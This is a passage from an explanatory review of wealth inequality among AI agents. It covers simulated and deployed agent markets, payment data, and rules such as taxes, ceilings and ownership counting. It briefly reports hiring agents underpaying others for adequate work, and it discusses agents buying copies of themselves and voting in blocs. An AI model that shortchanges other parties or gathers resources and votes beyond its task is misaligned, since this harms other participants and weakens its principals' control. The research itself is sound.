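| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gini coefficient of contracts | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Average quality of work, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Contracts were more concentrated in the market, but wealth was less concentrated. Liu and colleagues credit trade for the greater wealth and equality, but the two versions also paid agents differently. According to the published formulas, an agent working alone was paid in proportion to the quality of its work. In the market, the client paid the hiring agent in full even if the work was worthless, and 37 per cent of the work scored zero. Part of the market's advantage in wealth therefore probably comes from clients paying for failed work.

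This rule may also explain why wealth was more equal. Every agent received two tasks per round and could usually keep the difference between the client's payment and the winning bid, even if it never won a contract. That steady outside income would have narrowed the relative wealth gaps between agents.

Wealth differences lasted, but some agents changed rank. About a third of the agents in the poorest quarter after round 6 had left it by round 24. If early wealth had no bearing on later wealth, about three quarters would have left.

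The market worked only because its tasks were large. Liu and colleagues multiplied the rewards and the cost of doing the work by ten, but not the cost of deciding what to bid, whom to hire and how much to pay. Without this multiplier, agents spent more on these decisions than they could earn from the tasks, and they went bankrupt. In an economy of very small jobs, agents could therefore go broke from the cost of trading even if every deal were fair.

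Differences in model, skill and reputation all contributed to the inequality, so Diagon doesn't show what would happen to identical agents. The price of thinking varied by model family, and Claude's was about 13 times as high as DeepSeek's. Claude agents tended to end up poorer and DeepSeek agents richer. Liu and colleagues also tried a market with a single model family, but those agents still had different skills.

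Authority mattered too, although every agent had some. Agents that hired others could underpay them, and did so for 14 per cent of adequate work. The rate was 2 per cent for GPT agents and 17 per cent for agents running GLM, another model family.

Survival in Diagon depended on rank, so the poorest agent had to leave even if it was making a profit. In one run, Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, and every outcome they tested got worse.

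## Measured inequality in a deployed agent economy

Researchers could stop and rerun most of the economies described so far, but AITRAP is a public platform that launched in October 2026. Lei and Lei (2026) measured inequality among its agents over nine days in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*. They disclose a conflict of interest: the first author, Lei Zhenbing, created and runs the platform and owns one of the competing agents.

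AITRAP had 22 places for agents, called seats, each running a different commercial language model. The agents worked on six problems by adding nodes, which are pieces of reasoning that each build on an earlier node, the parent. By 26 October they had created about 96,000 nodes.

### How agents earn credits

An agent earns credits for each node it creates. At first the reward was 20 credits for deepening a line of reasoning, 40 for starting its first branch, and 10 for two rarer kinds of node, "converge" and "reconstruct". The agent keeps 89 per cent of the reward, the parent node's creator gets 10 per cent, and the platform gets 1 per cent. These credits are newly created, so the total grows with every node, unlike in a kinetic exchange model.

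The platform taxes each agent's earnings at 25 per cent on the first 200 credits of the day, 50 per cent on the next 200 and 75 per cent on the rest. An agent that earns 318 credits pays 50 on the first 200 and 59 on the other 118, or 109. The count of earnings restarts at midnight, so the tax depends on how fast an agent earns, not on how much it holds. An agent that earns 1,000 credits in one day pays 600, while one that earns the same amount over five days, at 200 a day, pays 250.

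When an agent first continues a taxed node, the platform refunds 90 per cent of the tax. Lei and Lei's wording suggests that the refund goes to the agent that paid the tax. In that case, an agent in the top band keeps about 92 of every 100 credits if its node is continued and 25 if it isn't. But Lei and Lei's companion paper, *How a Prediction Dies* (2026), describes the refund as going to the node's first descendant. Either way, most nodes bear the full tax, because 86.7 per cent had no descendants on 25 October.

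### From four leading agents to ten

The measurements cover the number of nodes each agent created and an activity score that the platform calculates, but not credit balances.

| | 19 October | 22 October | 24 October | 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of activity scores | – | 0.582 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| Gini coefficient of node counts | – | 0.745 | – | – |
| Top four agents' share of activity scores | 97.2% | – | – | 49.4% |
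| Top ten agents' share of activity scores | – | 92–93% | 92–93% | 92–93% |

The top-four share of 97.2 per cent and the Gini coefficient of 0.58 must describe different days, because if four of 22 agents hold 97.2 per cent of the total, the coefficient is at least 0.972 − 4/22, or 0.79. Counting all 22 seats, the coefficient for activity scores must therefore have fallen by at least about 0.2 between 19 and 22 October, after which it barely moved. By 25 October, activity had spread from four agents to ten. The top four had about half of the total, the next six had about 43 per cent, and the other twelve had the remaining 7 or 8 per cent.

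Node counts and activity scores differ because agents that write the most don't necessarily write what others build on. The table shows four agents on 25 October.

| Agent | Nodes | Activity score | Score per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 33,952 | 20,141 | 0.59 |
| agentglm | 2,928 | 18,907 | 6.5 |
| qwenwork | 8 | 7,782 | 973 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 3,533 | 178 | 0.05 |

The score seems to depend largely on how often agents continue a node. One node with about 5,960 continuations had a score close to that number. Lei and Lei suggest that taxes and refunds make the scores more equal than the node counts, but they don't show that either affects the score.

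The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.41 to 0.72 for activity scores and 0.57 to 0.84 for node counts. Lei and Lei calculated them by repeatedly drawing 22 agents at random, with replacement, from the actual 22. With so few agents, the result changes considerably depending on whether a draw includes one of the largest. The intervals indicate how much the coefficients might differ on a similar platform with other agents, not uncertainty about the coefficients for these 22.

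### What changed in between

The operator changed the rules twice during this period. On 19 October, it replaced the tax schedule, which had rates of 0, 50, 95 and 98 per cent, with the current one. This raised the lowest rate and cut the highest, so it is unlikely to explain why the leaders lost ground. On 21 October, the operator raised the reward for a converge node from 10 to 40 credits and the reward for a reconstruct node from 10 to 50. The same update changed the code that some agents used to choose their actions, which until then had simply favoured deepening.

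The second update could have spread activity more widely, but AITRAP was also only days old on 19 October, and agents that started slowly may have caught up. Lei and Lei do not attribute the fall to any one change. They did not archive the snapshots behind the 97.2 and 49.4 per cent figures, so nobody can now check the size of the fall.

The companion paper has better records of how one line of reasoning lost an early lead in bridges, which are nodes that connect two problems. On 20 October, five of the nine bridges led from this line, and the founder's agent predicted that it would keep its majority. By 25 October, it had only 9 of 79. An early leader in Pólya's urn tends to keep its share, but Lei and Lei suspect that the new rewards drew bridges from elsewhere in this case. Three agents had created 65 of the 79 bridges, so a few participants were enough to overturn the early pattern.

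### The rules as written and as run

The title of the main paper refers to a bonus that the platform announced on 21 October. It promised a tenfold reward for continuing a line of reasoning at depth four or more. The amount was roughly as announced, because the bonus of 180 credits plus the usual 20 for deepening makes 200. But the code paid it only under conditions that the announcement left out:

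- The new node is its creator's first continuation of the parent.
- No other agent has continued the parent before.
- The parent is a "deepen" node at depth four or more, and a different agent created it.
- The parent was its own creator's first "deepen" node at that point.

In the largest of the six problems, 354 new nodes met all four conditions, but only 36 earned the bonus. Lei and Lei found that the platform paid no bonus until another agent had continued the new node. None of the 301 nodes without such a continuation earned the bonus, compared with 36 of the 53 that had one. They could not explain why the other 17 did not earn it.

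Suppose agent A writes a deep node and agent B continues it. According to the announcement, B has earned the bonus, but in practice B must also write something that another agent chooses to continue. If A continues its own node first, nobody can earn the bonus for continuing it.

The hidden condition favoured agents that attracted followers over agents that got to a node first, but the sums were small. The 36 bonuses came to 6,480 credits, and paying all 354 would have cost 63,720. If about 73 per cent of the nodes in this problem were "deepen" nodes, as in a sample from the whole platform, those nodes alone would have earned about 780,000 credits in ordinary rewards, at 20 each. The bonuses paid were worth less than 1 per cent of that amount, and full payment would have been worth about 8 per cent. Lei and Lei don't report which agents received the 36 bonuses, so the effect on individual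 winners can't be traced.

Lei and Lei also emphasise that one node that later earned the bonus was created about 40 hours before the announcement. This is weak evidence that the rule was already running, because the platform may have paid the bonus after the announcement, and no record of the payment time survives. This node and the other three in the paper's examples all came from a seat that the founder was using.

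The official rules page was also out of date on rewards. On 26 October, it still listed 10 credits for converge and reconstruct nodes, five days after their rewards had gone up. Agents that had read the announcement could have profited from work that agents relying on the page would have undervalued. From 28 November, the platform recorded a reward of 100 credits for every kind of node, although the page still listed different amounts. Deepening then earned five times the listed reward, but this change came too late to affect the October measurements.

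### Chance, rules or operators?

The agents were not identical, since they ran different models and some ran far more often than others. By 25 October, six of the 22 seats had stopped sending the platform's regular activity signal. The node counts had a Gini coefficient of 0.745. Simple chance can't explain this, because the coefficient would have been below 0.01 if every node had been equally likely to come from any seat.

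The activity scores are harder to interpret. If 22 identical agents gained continuations through a Pólya's urn process, each starting with one ball, their Gini coefficient would average 0.48 and would reach 0.58 in about one run in twenty. On its own, the coefficient for activity scores is therefore only modest evidence that the agents differed. The same process would almost never produce a coefficient as high as the 0.745 found for node counts.

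Some seats may have had the same owner, and merging them raises the coefficient for scores from 0.577 to 0.625 and the top-four share from 49.4 to 56.7 per cent. The founder wrote the rules, decided when to change them and competed under them. According to Lei and Lei, other seats had continued the work of the founder's agent 13,476 times by 25 October, more than anyone else's. This could reflect favouritism, better nodes or an earlier start, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

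AITRAP is therefore better evidence about rules than about inequality. One documented case is enough to show that code can pay agents differently from the published rules, but nine days of activity scores can't show whether inequality is stable or moving toward condensation.

### Payments on a live network

Far more data exist on x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins. The payments appear on public blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 136.7 million payments made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. The payments came from 491,587 wallets and went to 116,781 wallets.

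| What each wallet did | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Number of payments made | 0.987 |
| Amount paid | 0.989 |
| Number of payments received | 0.998 |

These coefficients are close to the maximum, but they measure payments during a period, not balances, and a wallet is not the same as an agent. Half of the payments came from 112 wallets. After Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, three operators accounted for half. One recipient received 23 per cent of the payments.

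Much of the activity was not trade. Ling and colleagues classified 21 per cent of the payments as fictitious, mostly because three wallets had paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Another 64 per cent were between linked wallets. In one case, an operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to the operator's main wallet, which returned 98 per cent of the money to its source. The remaining 15 per cent of payments went to recipients outside any known group.

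Such payments cost operators almost nothing because intermediaries covered the blockchain fees. Services also ranked higher in public listings when they completed more transactions. The extreme Gini coefficients therefore partly reflect an incentive to generate payments. The largest sustained fall in activity began on the day the main intermediary started charging a fee, although some of the busiest operators also stopped around then.

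Earnings were also very uneven among sellers that advertised in the protocol's main directory. The listings named 811 wallets for payment on Base, and 187 of them had never received a payment. The other 624 had received a median total of $3.96, though 97 of them had received at least $100.

More recent data show a similar concentration of spending. For *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected data on 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, made across 16 blockchains from March to August 2026, and removed payments from a wallet to itself. Among the 813 buyers they studied closely, the top tenth accounted for 91 per cent of spending, and the largest buyer alone for 31 per cent. These buyers were unusual because they all later tried an established seller that was new to them. The researchers worked at Circle, which issues the main stablecoin used for these payments.

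The sums are still small. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, but the 84,314 sellers received an average of about $7.60 each.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents registered on Ethereum, so counting registered agents instead of wallets would not solve the problem of shared ownership. Payment records also don't show which model, if any, controls a wallet, so they can't show whether identical agents end up with unequal wealth.

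## Equal starting budgets and rules that keep them equal

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests reducing inequality in agent economies by giving each user the same starting amount of a special currency. The user's agents would spend it in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, datasets, specialised tools and priority slots for running tasks. The grant would go to each user, not to each agent, so running more agents wouldn't bring in more currency.

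The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island by bidding for everything on it with equal numbers of clamshells. The division passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One buys computing time for 60 credits and keeps 40, while the other buys a dataset for 30 and keeps 70. Neither envies the other if the first user values the computing time at least 30 credits more than the dataset, and the second values it at most 30 credits more.

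*Virtual Agent Economies* points out that, even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more skilfully or get more out of what it buys. The auction would also leave out people who have no agent.

Even with identical agents, the envy test applies only at the moment the auction ends. Agents would also pay one another. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, one can let the other have it in return for a payment and spend that money on something its user wants more. After such payments, the agents' balances start to differ.

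### How long an equal start lasts

The one-coin game gives an idea of how quickly equality fades. Suppose every agent starts with m units. After t payments per agent, a typical agent has made about t payments and received about t. Chance affects both numbers, and each has a variance of t, so the variance of the agent's balance is 2t. Until agents start to run out of money, the Gini coefficient is therefore approximately

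G ≈ √(2t)/(m√π)

When agents start with 100 units each and pay one unit at a time, the Gini coefficient is 0.08 after 100 payments per agent and 0.25 after 1,000. It approaches its long-run value of one half after on the order of 10,000 payments each. The number of payments needed grows with the square of the starting budget, so agents with ten units each need only on the order of 100. In simulations by Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, one-unit payments had not produced the final distribution after a million time steps.

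Larger stakes make wealth unequal much faster. In a yard-sale economy with stakes of 20 per cent, one trade per agent leaves half the agents with 120 units and half with 80, for a Gini coefficient of 0.10.

An equal start therefore does not last, and regular refills matter more. The table shows results for the one-coin game when a platform intervenes each time the agents have made an average of 100 payments. The mean balance is 100 units throughout.

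| Intervention after every 100 payments per agent | Long-run Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Collect 10% of every balance and share it equally | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Reset every balance to 100 | 0 to 0.08 |

In the middle row, each collection reduces the variance of the balances by 19 per cent, and the next 100 payments add 200 to it. The two effects balance when the variance is about 1,050 just before a collection. This policy also speeds up turnover. An agent 50 units ahead of the average typically loses half of that lead within about 660 payments, compared with about 2,500 without it.

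Platforms need to reset balances more often when budgets are small. To keep the coefficient below 0.1, a platform would have to reset them about every 157 payments if agents had 100 units each, but every one or two payments if they had ten.

*Virtual Agent Economies* mentions credits being "released and refreshed" to respond to changing priorities, not to preserve equality. Dworkin's theory offers a stronger reason for refills. Dworkin accepted inequality from gambles people choose to take, but not from bad luck they could not avoid. Agents in the one-coin game choose nothing, so all their luck is unavoidable.

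### Reserves, ceilings and credit

A platform can also restrict balances directly. Cao and colleagues added two limits to the one-coin game. An agent stops paying when its balance falls to a protected reserve, and it stops receiving payments when its balance reaches a ceiling.

A reserve reduces inequality by taking money out of play. If the mean balance is m and the reserve is a, agents play the ordinary game with an average of m − a units each. All the gaps between balances come from this part of the money, so the settled Gini coefficient is

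G = ((m − a)/m) × (1 + m − a)/(1 + 2(m − a))

When agents hold ten units on average, requiring each to keep a reserve of five lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.524 to 0.273. But it also raises the share of agents that cannot make the next payment from one in eleven to one in six. These agents still own five units each but cannot spend them. A reserve is more useful if agents can spend it on essentials, such as the compute they need to earn more.

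Credit has the opposite effects, because a debt limit works like a negative reserve. If agents can owe up to five units, a = −5 in the formula. The table compares the settled results for a mean balance of ten units.

| Rule | Gini coefficient | Agents unable to pay | Attempted payments that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve, ceiling or credit | 0.524 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Reserve of 5 | 0.273 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
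| Ceiling of 20 | 0.349 | 4.8% | 90.7% |
| Reserve of 5 and ceiling of 15 | 0.182 | 9.1% | 82.6% |
| Debt of up to 5 | 0.774 | 6.3% | 93.8% |

In this comparison, the ceiling lowers the Gini coefficient, nearly halves the share of broke agents and blocks hardly any extra payments overall. A ceiling of exactly twice the mean makes every balance from zero to the ceiling equally common. With a lower ceiling, more agents are near the ceiling than near zero, and many payments fail because the recipient cannot accept them.

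Cao and colleagues proved that, without a ceiling, raising the reserve never increases the settled Gini coefficient. They conjecture that higher reserves and lower ceilings also reduce inequality at every moment before the balances settle, and their numerical runs support this. Narrow limits also make the distribution of balances settle quickly. With a mean of seven, a reserve of five and a ceiling of ten, it was almost indistinguishable from its final form after five rounds.

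Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's simulation of debt shows why credit widens the gaps between agents. Their agents had an average balance of 1,000 and could owe up to 800 interest-free. Credit lowers the minimum balance from 0 to −800, but the mean stays at 1,000 because every unit one agent owes is an extra unit in another agent's account. The average distance from the minimum therefore rises from 1,000 to 1,800, and all the gaps between agents grow by 80 per cent. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9, with about 36 per cent of the agents in debt at any time. The coefficient can exceed 1 when some balances are negative.

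Interest makes credit harder to manage. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko simulated a bank that charged interest on loans and paid it on deposits. Depending on the settings, the agents steadily lost money to the bank or gained money from it.

### Stake limits, better odds and taxes

When stakes grow with wealth, as in the yard-sale model, wealth condenses unless something prevents it. A limit on stakes is not enough. In the simulations for *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, each of 1,000 agents staked its own fixed fraction of its wealth, and the researchers varied the largest fraction allowed. The poorer agent in each trade won with probability

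½ + f × (difference between the two balances)/(sum of the two balances)

Here f measures how much the rules favour the poorer agent. If f is 0.1 and one agent has three times as much as the other, the poorer agent wins 55 per cent of the time.

With even odds, a lower stake limit only delayed condensation. When the odds favoured the poorer agent, the Gini coefficient settled at a level that was lower for lower stake limits. With f at 0.3, a stake limit of 50 per cent or less drastically reduced the number of very poor agents.

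Economic growth can't replace these protections. In *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026) simulated yard-sale traders whose wealth also grew at random rates. When f was only 0.01, uneven growth left about 1 per cent of agents with any wealth, and raising the average growth rate from 10 to 50 per cent per step barely changed this. Faster growth reduced inequality only when the odds favoured the poorer agent more strongly. Equal growth leaves everyone's share unchanged, but it makes random gains and losses smaller relative to total wealth.

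A flat tax on wealth prevents full condensation even when the odds are even. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, studied a yard-sale economy that collects the same small fraction of every agent's wealth at each trade and shares the money equally. If the tax rate is τ, an agent with wealth w gains

τ × (mean wealth − w)

Agents below the mean wealth therefore gain, and those above it lose. An agent with almost nothing still gets a full share of the revenue, so its wealth cannot shrink to zero.

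For small stakes, the settled Gini coefficient is approximately

G ≈ 1/(1 + 2.37 × R^0.594)

where R is the tax rate per trade divided by the square of the stake, with both written as fractions of wealth. The table shows the tax needed to reach different levels of inequality.

| Target Gini coefficient | Tax per trade with 10% stakes | Tax per trade with 1% stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
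| 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.0023% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.095% |

Cutting stakes to a tenth cuts the necessary tax to a hundredth, so a stake limit that would fail on its own can greatly reduce the tax needed. Each further reduction in inequality requires a larger tax increase. Lowering the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25, for example, takes more than six times the tax.

The tax does not need a central fund. Cohen and Boghosian explain that the effect on the overall distribution is the same if the richer agent in each trade passes a small fraction of the wealth gap to the poorer one. A platform could build this transfer into every transaction.

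The tax also has to keep up with any advantage that wealth brings. Boghosian and colleagues tested odds that favour the richer agent in proportion to the difference in wealth. When this advantage exceeds the tax on the model's scale, part of the wealth condenses, and the richest agent's share is

1 − tax/advantage

If the advantage is twice the tax, one agent ends up with half of all the wealth. Simulations with 64 to 512 agents supported the formula, which was more accurate for larger groups. An economy where money buys better models would therefore need a higher tax than one where all agents trade equally well.

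A tax on transactions is easier to collect, but agents can avoid it by hoarding their money. When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko taxed every payment in their model and shared the revenue equally, few agents were left with almost no money.

How the platform uses tax revenue also affects inequality. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam and very rapid trading. If the platform keeps the money and all agents interact equally often, these taxes work like equal running costs and raise the Gini coefficient.

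### What the rules cost

Restoring every agent's balance to the same level can reward waste. If a platform tops up every balance to 100 credits each week, an agent that wastefully spends all 100 gets 100 new ones, while an agent that does the same work for 20 gets only 20. The careful agent gains nothing by saving, so its owner might as well let it spend the other 80 on something of little value. Giving every agent the same number of new credits each week avoids this problem but leaves larger gaps between balances.

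Equal payments also give owners a reason to open extra accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If each account gets 100 credits, an owner with ten accounts gets 1,000. Extra accounts undermine most of the other rules too:

- **Ceilings:** An owner with three accounts can hold three times the maximum.
- **Credit:** An owner can borrow up to the limit on each account and then abandon them all.
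- **Wealth taxes:** Splitting money between accounts doesn't reduce the tax, but it brings in more shares of the revenue.

Suppose the average balance is 100 credits and the tax is 10 per cent. An owner with 1,000 credits in one account pays 100 and gets 10 back. If the same owner splits the money among ten accounts, the total tax is still 100, but each account gets 10 back, so the owner pays nothing overall.

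*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends proof of personhood, which confirms that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID relies on people's connections to others it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the user's iris. These checks don't suit agents that work for companies, and a company can also create subsidiaries. Tomašev and colleagues would instead require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent identity linked to a verified legal owner before it can enter the market.

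Ceilings on balances can stop useful agents from working. An agent at its maximum balance has no reason to take another paid job, even one it would do better than any other agent. Its customers then have to settle for a worse agent or wait until it has spent some money.

Alternatively, limits can differ between agents. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes basing an agent's economic permissions on tests of how reliably it follows constraints, handles facts and behaves as intended. The agent's weakest result determines its limit, and its certification weakens over time unless it passes new tests. Because the limits are designed for safety rather than equality, a reliable agent could still become much richer than others. However, identical copies should qualify for the same limits, and a ceiling based on past earnings would not guarantee that.

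Some safety rules may make inequality worse. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. The deposit protects customers, but a broke agent could not afford it and so could not earn money from these tasks.

### What one platform can enforce

A platform that keeps the accounts can apply most of these rules automatically, but only to the money and trades it can see.

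| Rule | What the platform's software can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal grants and refills | Pay credits into every account | Identify all the accounts that share an owner |
| Reserve | Block payments that would use it | Protect money kept elsewhere |
| Ceiling | Reject payments above the maximum | Count balances on other platforms |
| Debt limit | Refuse further credit | Prevent borrowing elsewhere |
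| Stake limit | Block trades that risk too much of a balance | Control trades outside the platform |
| Better odds for poorer agents | Adjust fees or pay rebates | Decide who gets the better price in a negotiation |
| Wealth tax | Deduct it from balances | Tax money that has already left |

Giving the poorer agent better odds is the hardest rule to transfer from the models. A program can change the probabilities in a simulated bet, but in a real negotiation it can only compensate the poorer agent afterwards.

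The rules are easier to enforce if the currency has no use outside the platform. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses community currencies that people cannot exchange for other money, or can exchange only in small amounts. Such a currency would prevent agents from moving wealth off the platform to avoid a tax or ceiling. But agents need some connection to the wider economy to do useful work. *Virtual Agent Economies* also argues that no single participant controls how open an agent economy is, so changing its openness would require many participants to act together.

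Tomašev and colleagues propose that software within a market could impose strict quotas when an agent starts to monopolise computing resources, or raise transaction costs when a group of agents does. Under their proposal, governments would tax excessive accumulation of compute or power and agree on international standards. Without common standards, the richest agents on a platform that taxed wealth would have a reason to move to a competitor.

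## From rich agents to powerful owners

A tax or ceiling on balances applies to accounts, but the money in an account normally belongs to the agent's owner. To find out whether an agent economy is making anyone powerful, a platform has to add up the balances of each owner's agents.

### Adding up an owner's agents

Suppose 1,000 agents have independent balances that follow an exponential distribution, as in the one-coin game with large budgets. The Gini coefficient among agents is 0.5. If every agent has a different owner, the coefficient among owners is 0.5 too. If each owner has many agents, good and bad luck partly cancel out within each fleet. With k agents per owner, where k is at least ten or so, the coefficient among owners is approximately

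G ≈ 1/√(πk)

| Who owns the 1,000 agents | Gini coefficient among owners | Richest owner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 owners with one each | 0.50 | 0.75% |
| 100 owners with ten each | 0.18 | about 2% |
| Ten owners with 100 each | 0.06 | about 12% |
| One owner with 900, and 100 owners with one each | 0.94 | about 90% |

The formula assumes a large number of owners, and with only ten the average coefficient is closer to 0.05.

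A platform that measured inequality only between agents would report a coefficient of 0.5 in all four cases. That figure greatly overstates the inequality between owners in the second and third rows and greatly understates it in the last. In the last case, an owner with 900 agents nearly always holds between 88 and 92 per cent of the money because it has 90 per cent of the agents, so chance has little effect on the result.

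A low coefficient among owners can also mislead when there are few of them. The ten owners in the third row are almost equal, but each controls about a tenth of all the money, far more than anyone in the first row.

Luck matters more if an owner's agents tend to do well or badly together, as copies of one model may. If the balances within each fleet had a correlation of 0.16, for example, the coefficient for fleets of 100 would be about 0.23 instead of 0.06.

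The number of agents can be a poor guide to the number of owners. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of agents soon passed 1.6 million. Moltbook is a forum, so these figures concern accounts, not money, and the average doesn't show whether a few people registered most of the agents.

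### Profits that buy more copies

In the one-coin game, a larger balance doesn't bring in more income, so a lucky payment adds to an agent's wealth only once. This changes if the owner can spend its profits on more copies. Suppose a copy costs c and earns μ per month on average, after running costs. An owner with n copies earns nμ, which buys nμ/c more, so the next month it has

n × (1 + μ/c)

copies. If a copy costs $100 and earns $10 a month, every fleet grows by 10 per cent a month on average, whatever its size. An owner that gets a lucky $100 can buy one extra copy, and two years later that copy has become almost ten. If the owner had kept the money as cash, it would still have $100.

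The table shows many owners who each start with ten copies. Each month, a copy is equally likely to earn $30 or lose $10, for an average gain of $10. Owners can buy and sell fractions of a copy, as they can with rented computing time.

| What owners do with profits | Gini coefficient after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as cash | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Buy copies, each with its own luck | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
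| Buy copies that all share the same luck | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

When owners keep the cash, their average wealth eventually grows faster than the gaps between them. If they instead buy more copies of their agents, each with independent luck, their fleets soon become so large that luck averages out. The coefficient then levels off, but the early leaders stay ahead, as in Pólya's urn.

Wealth condenses only in the last row. If an owner's copies all succeed or fail together, each month multiplies its whole fleet by 1.3 or 0.9. Gaps between owners then compound as they do between households with separate investment risks. Real fleets would probably fall between the last two rows, because copies of one model share some mistakes but not all.

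This growth also needs enough customers. Once an owner's copies do all the work available to them, another copy earns nothing or only takes work from a rival.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that would buy copies of themselves without human help. To support itself, such an agent would have to earn enough to cover its model calls, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. If it had enough left over, it could buy a copy. One agent they mention published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. In April 2026, Qu, Zhao and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, though they expected falling costs to make this easier.

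They also describe three ways to divide the earnings:

- **Independent wallets:** Each copy keeps everything it earns.
- **A shared wallet:** All the copies pay into and draw from one account, which the developer can empty.
- **Two wallets:** Each copy has its own wallet, and once its balance passes a threshold, it sends part of the surplus to a wallet shared with the developer.

Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear first because they make money for developers. Both could hide a concentration of wealth. With two wallets, for instance, the copies' own balances would stay fairly similar while the developer's share grew, so a platform that monitored only the copies could report low inequality.

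Companies run by people eventually become hard to manage as they grow. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, suggests that firms run by AI agents may face weaker limits on growth. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. They also generate data as they work, which a firm can use to improve every copy at once. If this keeps lowering the cost of each additional unit of work, markets will tend to concentrate. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries. They present these effects as possibilities for research, and note that agents whose goals are hard to understand may also be hard to coordinate.

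### Controlling resources and votes

Money gives an owner power over others most directly when it can buy something they need and can't get elsewhere. Suppose a platform auctions a fixed amount of computing time each day, and all bidders spend everything they have and receive time in proportion to what they spend. The richest of 1,000 separately owned agents in the one-coin game would get about 0.75 per cent of the time, which is no threat to the others. An owner of 900 of the agents would get about 90 per cent and could resell some of it on its own terms.

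An agent can also control others without being wealthy. The elected leaders in Zhang and Shang's experiment had power over the other agents because they assigned the puzzles, even if they had little energy.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reviews two older arguments about how this kind of dependence becomes political. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence on it. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market position. The study also measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain and found that it increases from the models towards the resources needed to build them. An agent economy with thousands of small owners could therefore still depend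 on a few suppliers whose wealth would not appear in its accounts.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar concern from a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in which specialists answer in several rounds. One anonymous participant warned that established companies could squeeze out new AI laboratories by controlling computing power and distribution, or through exclusive supply deals. This is one person's opinion, but it describes the same route from market position to control.

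Money also gives power if a platform lets participants vote on its rules and gives richer ones more votes. Suppose each unit of money carries one vote. With 1,000 separately owned agents and exponential balances, the richest 187 hold half the money, so a slightly larger group could outvote everyone else. But its members would have to agree, and its membership would keep changing as balances shifted. An owner with 900 of the agents could decide every vote alone.

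Giving each agent one vote would not help, because that owner also has 90 per cent of the agents. Giving each owner one vote would reduce that owner's share to one vote in 101, as long as the platform knew who owned each agent.

When votes are weighted by wealth, an owner can use them to make a temporary lead permanent. In a yard-sale economy, a flat tax on wealth prevents full condensation. An owner that held most of the money for a single week could vote to abolish the tax. Wealth would then condense, although luck would still influence who ended up with it. The owner could also change the voting rules so that it kept control even after later losses. A platform that weights votes by wealth therefore can't rely on turnover alone to prevent entrenched power.

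### Copies with a shared goal

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* with an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one AI actor or eighteen. The answer matters for measuring wealth. If all eighteen have the same goal and can transfer money freely, how they divide it makes almost no difference to anyone else. With 18 units of money, the Gini coefficient within the group is 0 if each agent has one unit and 0.94 if one agent has them all, but the group can buy the same things in both cases.

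The division of wealth among the copies matters only if they can't pool their money. Even then, it limits how well the group works but is a poor measure of the group's influence over others.

A group with a shared goal can also have influence out of proportion to its size. Suppose 1,000 agents make decisions by simple majority, and 950 of them vote independently at random. If the other 50 always vote together, their side wins about 19 decisions out of 20, because the random votes nearly cancel out. Real voters have reasons for their choices, so the advantage would usually be smaller. It would disappear if most of the others formed a bloc of their own.

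Identical copies of a model may have different goals. Two copies may act for rival buyers in the same auction. Two different models may also work for the same owner and pursue the same goal. Sorting agents by model would therefore group some rivals together and separate some allies.

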